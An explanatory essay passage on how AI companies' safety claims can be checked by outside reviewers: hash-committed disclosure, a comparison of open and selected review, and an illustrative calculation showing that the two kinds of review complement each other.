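The companies could make their claims easier to check later without revealing anything now. Each could write a full description of its findings, add random text so that nobody could guess the contents, and publish the document's hash. When the danger has passed, it could release the document. Anyone could then confirm that the document was the original and judge whether "no immediate threat" had been fair.

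Outsiders can test the claim about the newer standards now, because those designs are public. Anthropic and OpenAI write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Cryptographers can keep attacking the new standards publicly, and some may know a branch of mathematics that neither company thought to try.

### Choosing between open and selected review

Open review and selected review have different strengths.

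| | Open review | Selected review |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | Potentially thousands, but possibly none | Usually a handful |
| Depth of access | Only what the company publishes | Internal documents and staff, and sometimes systems |
| Independence | Critics and rivals can take part | The company usually chooses the reviewers and can end their access |
| Speed | About a day for the Riemann proof, almost a year for DeepMind's safety case | Two to three months for METR's reviews of the August risk report |
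| Risk of misuse | High for weights and working attacks, low for most definitions and arguments | Lower, though reviewers can leak material or lose it to hackers |

How long a review takes depends more on the type of evidence than on who reviews it. Programs can check a formal proof overnight, but people need weeks to judge a safety case, and companies may release a new model in the meantime. Only selected reviewers can start before a release. Public reviewers don't need permission to start, although those who test a live system may need legal protection.

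Independence is harder to compare. DeepMind could not have stopped the six reviewers from publishing, but they had to guess at basic facts about the system. METR knew much more about Anthropic, but until recently Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing its views.

A company can often use both open and selected reviewers. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in a safety case, with 10% doubt about the argument and 10% about the confidential evidence. Open reviewers would catch 90% of flaws in the argument but none in the evidence. Selected reviewers would catch 50% of flaws in the argument and 80% in the evidence. If the two groups work independently and neither finds a flaw, the reader's confidence changes as follows.

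| Review that finds no flaw | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| Open review only | 88% |
| Selected review only | 92% |
| Both | 97% |

The numbers are invented, but the two groups would complement each other whenever they are good at finding different flaws. A company that publishes its argument and definitions loses little security and lets the selected reviewers spend more time on evidence that nobody else can see.

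The company still chooses who sees the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If such a body also assigned auditors to companies, companies could no longer choose lenient ones.
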